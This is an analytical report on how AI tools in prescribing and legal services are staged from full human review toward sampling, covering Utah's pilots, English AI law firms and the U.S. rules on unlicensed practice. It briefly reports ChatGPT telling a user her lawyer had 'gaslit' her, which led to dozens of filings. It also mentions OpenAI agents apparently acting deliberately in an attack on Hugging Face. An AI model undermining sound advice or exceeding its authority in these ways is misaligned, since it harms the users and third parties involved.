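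Some of the gap between 91 and 97 per cent is probably ordinary disagreement among doctors. In slides for the state's medical board, Utah reported that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. If that is right, 91 per cent may be close to the best score any renewal system could get from a single reviewer. Confirming how often reviewers agree would require two doctors to read the same ordinary cases independently, because second opinions on disputed cases alone are poor evidence of how often doctors agree in general.

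The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the company benefits when they agree with its product. The state has since started an independent evaluation. The published accounts also give percentages without the number of cases (Fierce Healthcare mentions only a "small sample"), so nobody can say how rare an error the review was likely to reveal. A pilot still in its first stage would have covered fewer than 250 patients under the original rule, but may have covered many more under the new one.

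The state had published an earlier update, about three months into the pilot, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in each disagreement on a published scale, and none of the reported cases rated higher than "minor-to-moderate". An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, though the office judged that the safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later stages.

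Doctronic may use the results to make the system less cautious. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, which might spare patients unnecessary appointments. But the 91 per cent concordance doesn't cover these additional approvals, because it was measured on cases the system classified as safe and they would come from cases it currently classifies as doubtful. The agreement provides for regular updates of this kind and does not restart the count of reviewed cases after an update.

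### The licensing board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, wrote to the AI policy office on 20 April 2026 recommending that the pilot be suspended immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state had signed the agreement the previous October, but the board's members learned of it only after the system was live.

The board also argued that renewals are not routine, because each one requires a clinician to reassess the patient, make any needed dose adjustment, and look for side effects, new interactions and signs that the drug no longer works. Patients who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. This harm differs from a dangerous interaction because the renewal follows the guidelines and the patient feels well enough, but a better treatment goes unused. A doctor who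 checks the system's draft against the same guidelines would probably approve it.

The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the directors of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the state's AI policy office concluded that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor was approving every renewal. Several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and the state had adopted many of their suggestions. The directors also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and that the law requires such recommendations to come from public meetings. They invited the board to examine concordance and escalation data and to comment on future proposals.

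The state's main argument was a sound reason not to suspend the pilot that week, but it does not resolve the board's objection to the later stages, when no doctor reads a renewal before the patient gets the drug. Prior review can show that ending it is safe only if it produces good enough data, and in April the office itself wrote that it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions.

Other critics focused on this transition. Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians, urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe, effective and fair. The consumer group Public Citizen objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review would become episodic instead of continuous. It cited Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), among others.

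Public Citizen is right about the design, since the third stage consists of occasional review. Whether this is a defect depends on what continuous review achieves when doctors have hundreds of similar drafts to read. Doctronic answered, in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, that it was taking part in the process "as designed", with doctors involved throughout.

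As a result of the dispute, the board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the office to discuss proposals before approval.

### Health records and riskier drugs

Critics had also complained that the system renews drugs without seeing the patient's medical record. Two weeks after refusing to suspend the pilot, the state discussed this complaint in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). A Surescripts record shows what the patient collected from the pharmacy. A full health record might also show that the patient's kidneys have deteriorated since the last prescription, that a patient taking an antidepressant has been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, or that a specialist told the patient to stop the drug last month.

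The office considered three options. The first would let Doctronic renew a drug only if it retrieved the patient's record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment. The second would require Doctronic to recommend one or the other on the first or second visit, and write down the reason if the patient declined. The third was to change nothing.

The office recommended the second option. Its best argument was that a strict requirement would probably exclude many of the people who most need an easier way to renew, since by one estimate 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also argued that conventional renewals often involve just as little information. A busy doctor may approve a queue of requests without looking at recent tests, telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients they have never met, and pharmacists in Utah can issue an emergency refill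 without the prescriber's permission.

The office acknowledged that these comparisons are imperfect. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember her, but a chatbot can do neither. Past records also matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot's renewals are for.

Two other arguments in the memorandum are weaker. The office relied on a doctor reviewing every renewal in the first stage, but doctors will no longer review every renewal if the pilot succeeds. It also argued that the drug list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum it proposed requiring up-to-date laboratory results before renewals of three drugs that prevent blood clots (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel), and a blood test around the first renewal of chlorthalidone, a diuretic. All four were on the list. A patient who declines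 access to her record would have to supply these results herself.

The office also proposed that patients on one of the three clot-preventing drugs answer questions about bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned operations before each renewal. A single "yes" would send the case to a doctor. Patients would get 30 days' supply at first, see a doctor after about 90 days, and have a doctor's review twice a year after that. Under the proposal, the system could never renew a short course of steroids on its own.

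Rules like these set a minimum of human involvement for a drug at every stage of the programme. A patient on apixaban would still see a doctor even if the programme moved to sampling review. The rules address the board's worry about reassessment more directly than the three stages do, because the doctor sees the patient and can change the treatment, whereas a sampling reviewer reads a few old decisions.

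The office also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. According to its FAQ, it has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug. The office asked Doctronic to delete a sentence from its terms of service saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The state's slides for the board list better access to records and clearer liability terms among the improvements to the pilot.

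### Five pilots compared

Utah's second agreement was with Legion Health, whose system renews psychiatric prescriptions, as TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reported in April. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that the state announced in October 2026. Of these, August AI also renews existing prescriptions, Nolla Health treats acne, and Expect Fitness plans exercises for women with pelvic floor disorders such as incontinence.

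| Pilot | What the system may do | Stages of review | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs | Prior review of 250 patients (now 250 prescriptions per medication group); retrospective review for the next 1,000 patients; then 5–10% a month | Benchmarks without numbers; the office's approval |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Prior review of 250 requests; retrospective review of the next 1,000; then a random monthly sample | Concordance over 98%, then over 99% |
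| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild to moderate acne and prescribe treatments for the skin | Prior review by two doctors; retrospective review of all cases; then at least 10% | At least 95% concordance and no missed hard stop |
| August AI | Renew maintenance drugs for stable adults | Prior review; retrospective review in later stages | Benchmarks (Holland & Knight give no figures) and the office's approval |
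| Expect Fitness | Assign diagnosis codes and draft home exercise plans | Physical therapists review the plans at first; lighter review later | Benchmarks (Holland & Knight give no figures) and the office's approval |

According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's concordance must be above 98 per cent in the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and above 99 per cent in the next 1,000, which allows at most nine. The higher threshold applies once doctors can no longer stop a prescription in advance. Doctronic's 91 per cent would mean about 22 disagreements in 250 recommended renewals, so it would fail both Legion's first gate and Nolla's.

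With the 97 per cent figure, Doctronic would pass Nolla's gate but fail Legion's. A gate therefore needs a definition of concordance as well as a threshold. Nolla has two doctors review each prescription in the first stage. If one approves and the other objects, the case could count as agreement, disagreement or half of each, and that choice could decide whether Nolla advances.

The cases in which the AI must stop also differ by task. Legion's system must hand over the case if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks for a human. It must not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. Nolla's system must block or escalate cases where the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne or a condition that makes the treatment unsafe.

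Requiring zero missed hard stops is a sensible addition to a concordance rate, because a 95 per cent rule alone counts five harmless disagreements about a cream the same as five prescriptions that pregnancy should have ruled out. However, the zero-miss requirement can only cover misses that somebody detects.

Nolla's system goes further than the renewal tools because it makes the initial treatment decision. With a renewal, a clinician has already examined the patient and chosen the drug, and the system checks whether anything has changed. Nolla's app scores acne from facial photographs taken at five angles and selects a treatment from a short list. Yet its required concordance is lower than Legion's. This may be reasonable because the treatments are applied to the skin and several may suit the same patient, so doctors often choose differently. The office's principle is to require more evidence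 as risk rises, but it has not published a method for converting risk into a required concordance percentage.

### What changed in October 2026

The clearest improvement in the newer pilots, Nolla Health and Expect Fitness, over Doctronic's original terms is a way back to an earlier stage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains in its FAQ that the companies must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours. The autonomous part of the service then pauses immediately, and doctors return to reviewing everything. Doctronic's agreement allows the office to end the pilot at any time but sets no event that automatically restores prior review. In the sampling stage of the newer pilots, doctors must also review every case in which someone reports harm or a clinician disagrees.

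The state is also relying less on companies to assess themselves. The office will send new proposals to outside evaluators it has approved, as well as to the clinicians and licensing boards it already consults. Once a pilot is running, independent auditing firms and academic health organisations are to examine its decision logs, with patients' identities removed, and test its safeguards. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* presented the partnership with third-party evaluators alongside the new pilots on 5 October.

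This meets part of the American College of Physicians' demand for independent validation. Auditors who read the logs can confirm that a company has counted its disagreements honestly and that its hard stops work. They would need information from after the renewal to learn whether a patient was harmed, and a decision log may not contain it.

The state expanded the programme before any tool had completed its stages. The October pilots introduced diagnosis and first-time prescriptions while Doctronic was still trying to qualify for unsupervised renewals. Each new tool starts under human review, so the immediate risk is limited, but the state approved these harder tasks without evidence from a later stage of automated renewals. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have agreed to run future pilots (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Doctronic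 hopes to add injectable drugs to its list once the system has proved safe.

In August 2026, ten months into its twelve-month agreement, Doctronic was still in the first stage. The office wrote in its FAQ that month that it had not yet decided whether to continue the agreement past October, when the term ended. The law allows up to two extensions of twelve months each. If the office grants one, it will probably have to decide first whether to end prior review for the most commonly prescribed drugs, because their groups will reach 250 prescriptions soonest.

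## How are levels defined and staged in legal advice?

Legal advice has fewer automation scales than medicine, and no legal regulator appears to have adopted one. Two proposals, from 2020 and 2021, rate software on levels copied from those for automated driving. The rules that lawyers and software companies must follow depend instead on whether someone has applied the law to a particular person's case and whether a licensed professional is responsible for the result.

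### Two scales borrowed from driving

*An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (Eliot, 2020) proposed seven levels, partly because law firms had no good way to compare the claims made by sellers of legal software.

| Level | Name | What belongs there | Eliot's view of its status in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Work on paper | In use |
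| 1 | Simple assistance | Word processing, spreadsheets, online documents | Widely in use |
| 2 | Advanced assistance | Plain-language search, machine learning that predicts case outcomes | Some use |
| 3 | Semi-autonomous | Knowledge-based systems and machine learning that reason about the law | Mostly prototypes and research |
| 4 | Domain autonomous | Legal reasoning without human help in one area of law | None yet |
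| 5 | Fully autonomous | The same in every area of law | None yet |
| 6 | Superhuman | Legal reasoning beyond human ability | May never exist |

The upper levels rank systems by what they can do. Level 5 adds breadth to Level 4, and Level 6 adds ability, but neither step indicates who must check the work. A program that reasons well about disputes between landlords and tenants is at Level 4 whether a lawyer at a legal aid office reads every letter it drafts or a tenant uses it alone at home. Deciding who should check the work is harder at Level 6, because a lawyer who disagreed with the software might usually be wrong.

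Eliot intended the levels to describe the general state of the technology, so an office that does by hand what software could do is not at Level 0. This is reasonable for tracking progress in a field, but a regulator deciding how much review to require needs a description of the particular use, which these levels leave out.

Eliot's examples for Levels 2 and 3 are mostly techniques, and machine learning appears in both, although he wrote that he would avoid tying his levels to particular techniques. He admitted that sellers would fight over the boundaries between these levels and offered only a "reasonableness test" until a standards body could certify products. He also saw that a company could choose an area of law so narrow that claiming autonomy in it would be trivial. Companies might also avoid the scale altogether, because advertising a product as Level 4 could expose them to legal claims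 if it did not deserve the rating.

A scale for document review follows the levels of driving automation more closely. In *Pushing the Accelerator*, Seymour put most tools of the time at Level 1 but said the first tools for standard documents, such as non-disclosure agreements, were moving towards Level 3. From Level 4, users are no longer expected to provide any input. Seymour was chief operating officer of Della, which sold document review software and sponsored the article. He rated Della's product as a mixture of Levels 2 and 3, depending on how a customer set it up and how much the customer trusted it.

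So Seymour was rating the use as well as the software, which is closer to what a regulator needs. Unlike Eliot, he also tied a duty to the levels. He thought lawyers need not ask for a client's consent to use a tool at Level 2 or below, because the lawyer still controls the output, but probably should from Level 3 up. The suggestion has some logic, but it would have exempted some uses of his own product, and it relies on the seller and the customer to do the rating themselves.

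### Information and advice

American law instead mainly distinguishes between what counts as practising law and what doesn't. Each state sets its own definition, and most resemble the American Bar Association's model definition, which Eliot quotes. That definition covers applying legal principles and judgment to a person's circumstances or objectives when this requires legal training. Its examples are advising people on their rights, drafting or completing legal documents, representing someone before a court, and negotiating on someone's behalf.

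Legal advice applies the law to a particular person's circumstances, which general information does not do. A website that states how many days' notice a landlord must give is providing general information. If a tenant enters the date on her own notice and the website replies that the notice is defective and she can stay, it is giving legal advice. A chatbot can move from information to advice between one message and the next, without any change in the software, because the user has added a detail.

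The ban on unauthorised practice of law creates something close to a two-level scale. Anyone can publish legal information without professional review, but a licensed lawyer must answer for legal advice. The lawyer may use an AI program to prepare that advice, and the ban exempts people who handle their own cases. But a company ordinarily cannot start with lawyers reviewing every answer and then earn permission to drop that review by showing good results.

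There are exceptions for particular tasks. Utah's highest court, for instance, lets estate agents complete state-approved forms for property sales and advise their customers about those forms. This permission resembles an operating domain because it covers certain forms in one kind of transaction. However, the court granted it to an occupation, and no estate agent had to pass through stages of review to get it.

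The two-step arrangement classifies answers by how specific they are, which is only loosely related to how dangerous they are. A correct answer to one tenant could break the ban, while a general page with the wrong deadline for appeals could mislead thousands of people without breaking it.

The ban is also more recent than it may seem. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes how open American legal practice was in the early nineteenth century. An 1842 New Hampshire law, for example, gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise. Illinois was stricter. In 1841 its supreme court refused a brief signed by an unlicensed agent, reasoning that licensing protected litigants from the mistakes of "pretenders". Lawyers faced stronger competition from corporations later in the century, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services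 to customers. The ban has therefore long served both to protect clients and to limit who may compete for them.

### A lawsuit against OpenAI and a bill in New York

One of the first cases on whether the ban applies to a chatbot is in Illinois. Kalish describes what the insurer Nippon Life alleges. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he told her that the release she had signed prevented this. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. It answered that he had, and she dismissed her lawyers and used it to draft a motion to reopen the case.

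According to the complaint, as reported in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, 21 motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements followed in the first case, and then a new lawsuit. Kalish counts more than 60 filings in total, at least one with an invented citation. Nippon is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

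In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. Its motion describes ChatGPT as a tool that predicts words and "not a 'person'" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney*, 2026). OpenAI also argues that such a tool cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's other claims require. Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which is responsible for the tool it made. Nippon has also pointed the court to OpenAI's report on the July attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI described its own agents as knowing certain facts and deliberately acting on them.

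OpenAI can praise ChatGPT's help for people without lawyers and also call it a mere predictor of words, though Kalish accuses the company of being inconsistent. A book of legal forms is also useful without being a person. Nippon's reply is harder to answer, because OpenAI is a legal person and chose to offer the service.

Nippon sued under the older Illinois statute, which was written for unlicensed individuals, and did not plead the 1917 ban on corporations practising law, though Kalish considers it the obvious fit. The court could therefore reject the claim without deciding whether a company that runs a chatbot is practising law. The case was still pending in October 2026.

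If the court decides whether ChatGPT's help counts as practising law, it will probably answer yes or no, and neither answer would create an intermediate stage. If the help counts, a good record of accuracy would not make it lawful, and if it doesn't, the ban would not require a lawyer to check anything. The alleged harm is also unusual for a dispute over advice, because the party suing is the opponent who had to respond to the filings. A stage that measured only the user's satisfaction would not have detected that harm.

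A user who asks a public chatbot about a case also risks having to show the conversation to the other side, even if the advice is sound. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York, Jed Rakoff, held that documents a criminal defendant had created with a public AI tool were not privileged, even though he later gave them to his lawyer. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* explains that the tool's privacy policy counted against him because it let the provider collect and use what he typed. The judge also refused to apply the separate protection for material prepared for a lawsuit.

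New York legislators have proposed to enforce the existing line more strictly. StateScoop reported that Senate Bill 7263 would bar chatbots from giving a "substantive response, information, or advice" that would amount to practising law, medicine or another licensed profession without a licence. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that users could sue for their actual losses, and for legal fees if the violation was wilful. A notice that the chatbot is not human would not be a defence. Whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot would be liable, but a developer that only licenses the underlying model would not, so a tenants' charity that put a licensed model on its website would carry the risk itself.

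Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends and unauthorised practice begins. This is fair, although the vagueness comes from the old definitions that the bill borrows. Courts would have to apply those definitions more often, because a human who gives unlicensed advice may do it a few times a week, whereas a chatbot could come close to the boundary in thousands of conversations a day.

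The bill reached its third reading in the Senate in both 2025 and 2026, but the Senate sent it back to the Rules Committee each June, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). The Senate also amended it in May 2026, so some of the details above may have changed. Like the Illinois statutes, it provides no way for a chatbot to earn an exemption.

### How much a lawyer must check

American legal work has graded review, but within the profession. In July 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, on lawyers' use of generative AI. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own rules of conduct for lawyers. Under the opinion, how much verification a lawyer owes depends on the tool and the task.

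In one of its examples, a lawyer has many long contracts to summarise. She can have the tool summarise some of them first, then read those contracts herself and compare. If the summaries are accurate, she may not have to read all the rest. A tool built for legal work, or a task such as generating ideas, may need less checking, particularly if she has used the tool before and has good reason to rely on it. For a court filing, she must check the citations and the arguments because she is responsible to the court for both.

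The contract example is a small staged programme in which the lawyer fully reviews a subset first, then moves to less review if the summaries prove accurate. The opinion does not specify how many contracts to test, how many errors are too many, or how similar the remaining contracts must be to the tested ones. A tool that handles fifty ordinary leases correctly may still miss an unusual termination clause in the fifty-first. Each lawyer sets her own criteria for reducing review, and normally nobody else learns what they were.

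The opinion also bars lawyers from relying on the tool alone to advise a client or negotiate the client's claim, however well the tool performs in tests. Good test results can therefore justify checking only a sample of the material that goes into the advice, but not of the advice itself. Unlike Seymour, the committee tied the client's consent mainly to whether confidential information would go into a tool that learns from what users enter, which has little to do with the tool's level of automation.

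### Garfield.Law

England has gone further by licensing a firm whose product is the software. English law lets anyone give general legal advice and reserves only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people and firms. A company therefore needs authorisation to take customers' claims through the courts. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, whose AI system helps businesses recover unpaid debts. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that authorisation took eight months.

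For example, a plumber whose customer has not paid a £900 invoice uploads the invoice and any contract. The system checks whether the claim is too old and, if the customer is a company, whether it appears solvent, then advises him whether he has a case. He can then choose a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. If the customer replies with excuses, the system prompts him for any missing facts and drafts a response. After that, it can issue a claim, request judgment if the customer ignores it, answer a defence, and prepare the papers for trial.

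Several restrictions define Garfield's operating domain. It handles only claims of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. It cannot propose case law, which the SRA considers a high-risk area for language models. A rule-based system controls the overall process, and the language model works within it. Philip Young, the founder, says in *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) that this arrangement greatly reduces invented content.

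The SRA calls Garfield "not autonomous" because the client must approve every step. The plumber can confirm that the invoice was for £900 and that he finished the job in March, but he cannot judge whether the letter answers a defence correctly, which is why he needed a law firm. Client approval is therefore a good check on the facts and on whether to proceed, but a poor check on the law. If lawyers stopped reading the documents first, Garfield would still count as "not autonomous" under the SRA's description, even though no lawyer would be reviewing its legal work.

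So far, lawyers have been reading the documents that the system produces. The SRA wanted closer oversight of claims during the launch, and Young read every document. He planned to move to what he called a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident of their quality. This sequence is almost the same as in Utah's prescribing pilots, but the condition for moving to the next stage is different. The SRA's announcement gives no number of cases, error rate or date at which the closer oversight would end, and as Young described the plan, the move depended on his own confidence.

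The SRA holds named solicitors responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and it requires the firm to carry insurance. This gives Young a strong reason not to relax the review too early. It also lets the regulator leave the amount of review largely to the firm, much as Opinion 512 leaves it to the lawyer.

A year later the sampling stage had apparently not begun. In April 2026 Young told Thomas that a lawyer still checked documents created with a language model before the firm issued them. In July *A Spotter’s Guide to the AI Law Firm* (Wooff, 2026) described Young as reviewing AI-generated content and handling escalations. Young now doubts the value of this review. He says lawyers rarely change the drafts, so "the human-in-the-loop might be more a risk factor than a benefit".

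He may be right, since a tired reviewer can spoil a correct letter. But a low rate of corrections could mean either that the drafts are good or that the reviewers are inattentive, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which. Young also has a commercial interest in the first explanation, because a lawyer who reads every document is expensive for a firm that charges £7.50 for a letter. A published count of the corrections and how serious they were would help outsiders judge.

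Garfield won its first trial on 14 May 2026. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance consultant, was owed £7,000 by a client who had brought a counterclaim. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that she used Garfield for all the work before the trial, including four witness statements. A human barrister argued the case at a three-hour hearing, and the judge awarded her the full sum. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* reports that she paid about £400 in Garfield's fees, while the other side had hired both a solicitor and a barrister.

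Accounts differ on how much lawyers contributed. Owens (2026), in *A British AI law firm just won a court case*, writes that Garfield prepared every document without any human lawyer. This is hard to reconcile with what Young told Thomas a month before the trial, that a lawyer checks such documents before the firm issues them. Young's description of his procedure is the better evidence. If the firm followed it here, the system that won the case was working under prior review by a lawyer.

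One win is weak evidence of quality. The dispute depended on an oral agreement, so the judge's view of the witnesses and the barrister's advocacy probably mattered a lot. The Law Gazette notes that the judgment has not been published, so outsiders can't see what the judge thought of the papers. Garfield reports more than 600 claims started and more than £500,000 recovered or resolved in just over a year, but its figures don't include how many claims failed or how many users it wrongly told not to sue.

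Litigation has a check that prescribing lacks, because an opponent reviews the work. Young says that the other side's lawyers and the judge scrutinised Garfield's papers. An opposing solicitor has every reason to look for a wrong date or a claim that is out of time, but no reason to mention that the plumber forgot to claim interest. The opponent's review therefore catches errors that favour the client but misses many that hurt him. If the debtor pays or never responds, the other side might not read the papers closely.

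### LawFairy

The SRA authorised a second technology-only firm, LawFairy, in February 2026. LawFairy (2026) describes its model as fully deterministic, which means that the same facts always produce the same result. LawFairy's founder, Raj Panasar, is a former corporate lawyer who learnt to program and wrote the rules of British immigration law into decision paths. For £149, customers get a report on whether they are eligible for, say, a visa or citizenship. If they want advice on what to do next, LawFairy refers them to another law firm.

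In Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*, Panasar said the system needs no ongoing supervision because he and others, including immigration lawyers, had tested it thousands of times. LawFairy claimed from the start that it could operate without routine review, a stage Garfield was still working towards after a year. The SRA has not published a separate standard for operating without such review. An SRA spokesperson told Thomas that the regulator authorised LawFairy in the same way as any other law firm.

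One reasonable argument for treating the two firms differently is that a tester who follows a path through fixed rules once knows the next person with the same facts will get the same answer. A language model may word its answer differently each time, and sometimes reach a different one, so a past check is less informative about the next case. Panasar goes further and calls statistical AI "fundamentally unsuitable" for regulated legal work, where he thinks an answer is either right or wrong.

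A consistent system can still be wrong. If Panasar has misread a rule about absences from the country, every applicant it affects gets the same wrong report, and checking more reports against the same rule would not reveal the mistake. He also updates the rules himself when the law changes. Sönke Lund, who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, warned in Thomas's article that such a system may miss an exception or an element of discretion that the encoded rules do not capture.

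LawFairy tries to handle this by stopping when a case needs human judgement. Its head of commercial, Sebastian Jenks, told Thomas that the system then organises the evidence and flags the case for a human, for example when the outcome depends on whether an official will believe the applicant or whether removal would be a disproportionate interference with family life. Users can also bring in a regulated adviser at any point. But the system would not flag a case that raises an exception nobody encoded, because the case would look like an ordinary one.

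The way facts enter the system may be another weak point. The Law Gazette reports that LawFairy uses generative AI to create a clear interface and rules to determine the legal outcomes. If that interface also interprets what users write, it could misread "I was away most of last summer" and pass the wrong number of days to a correct rule. The resulting report would look as authoritative as an accurate one. Testing the rules would not reveal this error, but testing whole conversations might.

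The two firms also show that Eliot's levels do little to help a regulator. His examples place knowledge-based systems like LawFairy at Level 3, but LawFairy works without routine supervision in one small area of law, which fits his description of Level 4. Garfield could also claim Level 4 if its drafts are as good as Young believes, even though a lawyer still reads them. The SRA had to consider the size of the claims, the ban on case law, the insurance and the names of the responsible solicitors, none of which a level specifies.

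### Utah's legal services sandbox

Utah has an older sandbox for law, separate from the scheme for its clinical pilots. The state's supreme court, which regulates legal practice, started it in August 2020. It allows companies not owned by lawyers, and services not delivered by lawyers, to operate under supervision. The founding order, reprinted in papers for a regulatory reform committee (Utah Supreme Court, 2025), expressly includes practising law through technology platforms. The court's Office of Legal Services Innovation assesses each applicant, recommends whether the court should admit it, and can require data from it afterwards.

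The office rates each applicant as low, moderate or high risk. It looks mainly at the danger of poor-quality service and of companies selling people services they don't need (Silicon Slopes, 2020). The office's categories also record whether a lawyer takes part. In December 2020 the Utah Supreme Court (2020) authorised DSD Solutions, which the office had rated moderate risk, to act as a "software provider with lawyer involvement", but only for completing legal documents.

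This comes closer to a level of automation than anything in the Illinois statutes. The authorisation identifies the provider as software, requires a lawyer's involvement and restricts the task. But "involvement" could refer to different stages of review. It could mean that a lawyer reads every document before the customer receives it, or that a lawyer helped write the template and is available if someone complains.

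The founding order is most distinctive in requiring the office to measure risk against the help that people can currently get. For many people, the court adds, that is no legal help at all, and it cites a finding that 82 per cent of the legal needs of poorer Utahns go unmet. By this standard, software that is worse than a good lawyer can still deserve approval. Utah's prescribing pilots use a stricter measure in their first stage, when the system has to agree with a doctor.

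The comparison makes sense as long as bad advice is no worse than none, but sometimes it is worse. A tenant without advice may ask for help at the courthouse, but if the software wrongly tells her that she has no defence, she may move out instead. According to Nippon, Dela Torre had received correct advice from a lawyer before a chatbot encouraged her to reject it. The order also focuses on risk to the consumer, so the costs that Nippon says it had to bear may not count.

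The order requires the office to set thresholds for acceptable harm, based on how likely and how serious the harm would be. This is more explicit than anything the SRA has published about Garfield. Companies can leave the sandbox for the general legal market if the office recommends it. The Utah Supreme Court's 2020 order for the company Tanner refers to the office certifying that the company has complied with all requirements and that its services "are not causing harm to consumers". No large legal practice, human or automated, could meet that condition if it were read literally, so in practice someone has to decide how much harm is tolerable and how to detect it.

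The sandbox now covers AI explicitly. Superlegal's *Utah Consumer Disclosure & Regulatory Status* tells customers that the company is authorised to practise law in Utah but is not a traditional law firm and is not owned by lawyers. Its sign-up notice adds that services under the pilot may include artificial intelligence. The notice also invites feedback to the court's innovation committee, which gives customers somewhere to complain about problems they notice.

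IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, has published interim evaluations of the sandbox's process and outcomes. These call for some caution because the institute has a stake in the result. In 2019 it developed the model that the sandbox follows, and the founding order lists it among the office's first supporters, through contributions in kind. Because of this history, it may also know the programme better than anyone else.

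## Who enforces a level once it is set?

Enforcement of a level of automation is split among several parties. If an AI tool renews prescriptions in Utah, a state office can withdraw its exemption, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can treat it as an unauthorised medical device, an insurer can refuse to pay for it, and an injured patient can sue. Most of these parties depend on documents the company supplies, so they may not know whether a doctor is reading the drafts. Legal tools have fewer enforcers, mainly the courts and the bodies that license lawyers, because device law and medical billing do not apply to them.

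### The office that granted the exemption

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a licensing rule only with the agreement of the agency that regulates the industry. For the prescribing pilots, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. Mello notes in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that the state's promise to Doctronic depends on the contract, so the company would again face the ordinary ban on prescribing without a licence if its system started changing doses.

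This is a powerful sanction, since the service could not lawfully continue without the exemption. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy learns most of what happens from Doctronic's own monthly reports. About three months into the pilot, it had received two and found them in "substantial compliance" with the contract. Even a complete report can omit how carefully the doctors worked. An official who reads that they agreed with 91 per cent of renewals cannot tell whether they spent four minutes or four seconds on each case. Utah's new outside auditors will see more of actual practice, but they too will learn this only if the decision logs record it.

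The five people overseeing the programme are AI specialists, and none is a doctor, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The state's Medical Licensing Board has more clinical knowledge but can only advise. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the board believes it is best placed to judge whether a prescription renewal meets the standard of care.

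Nolla Health, the acne company, met the board before its pilot started, so a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of its prescriptions, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports. For the first 100 patients, the reviews take place before the prescriptions go out. For the next 400, they take place weekly, after the prescriptions have gone out. Someone from outside the company will therefore be able to notice careless reviewing, which would be hard to detect from a monthly percentage.

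### When software counts as a medical device

The FDA's authority over a product depends on its intended use, meaning the purpose its maker gives it in labels, advertising and other statements. Software intended to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device. If a company sells one without the authorisation it needs, the FDA can send a warning letter, seize the product or ask a court to stop the sales.

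In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explain the test, which has four conditions:

- The software does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record.
- It supports a health professional or gives that professional recommendations.
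- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional need not rely primarily on the software.

The company itself decides whether its product meets the conditions. If it does, the company files nothing with the FDA.

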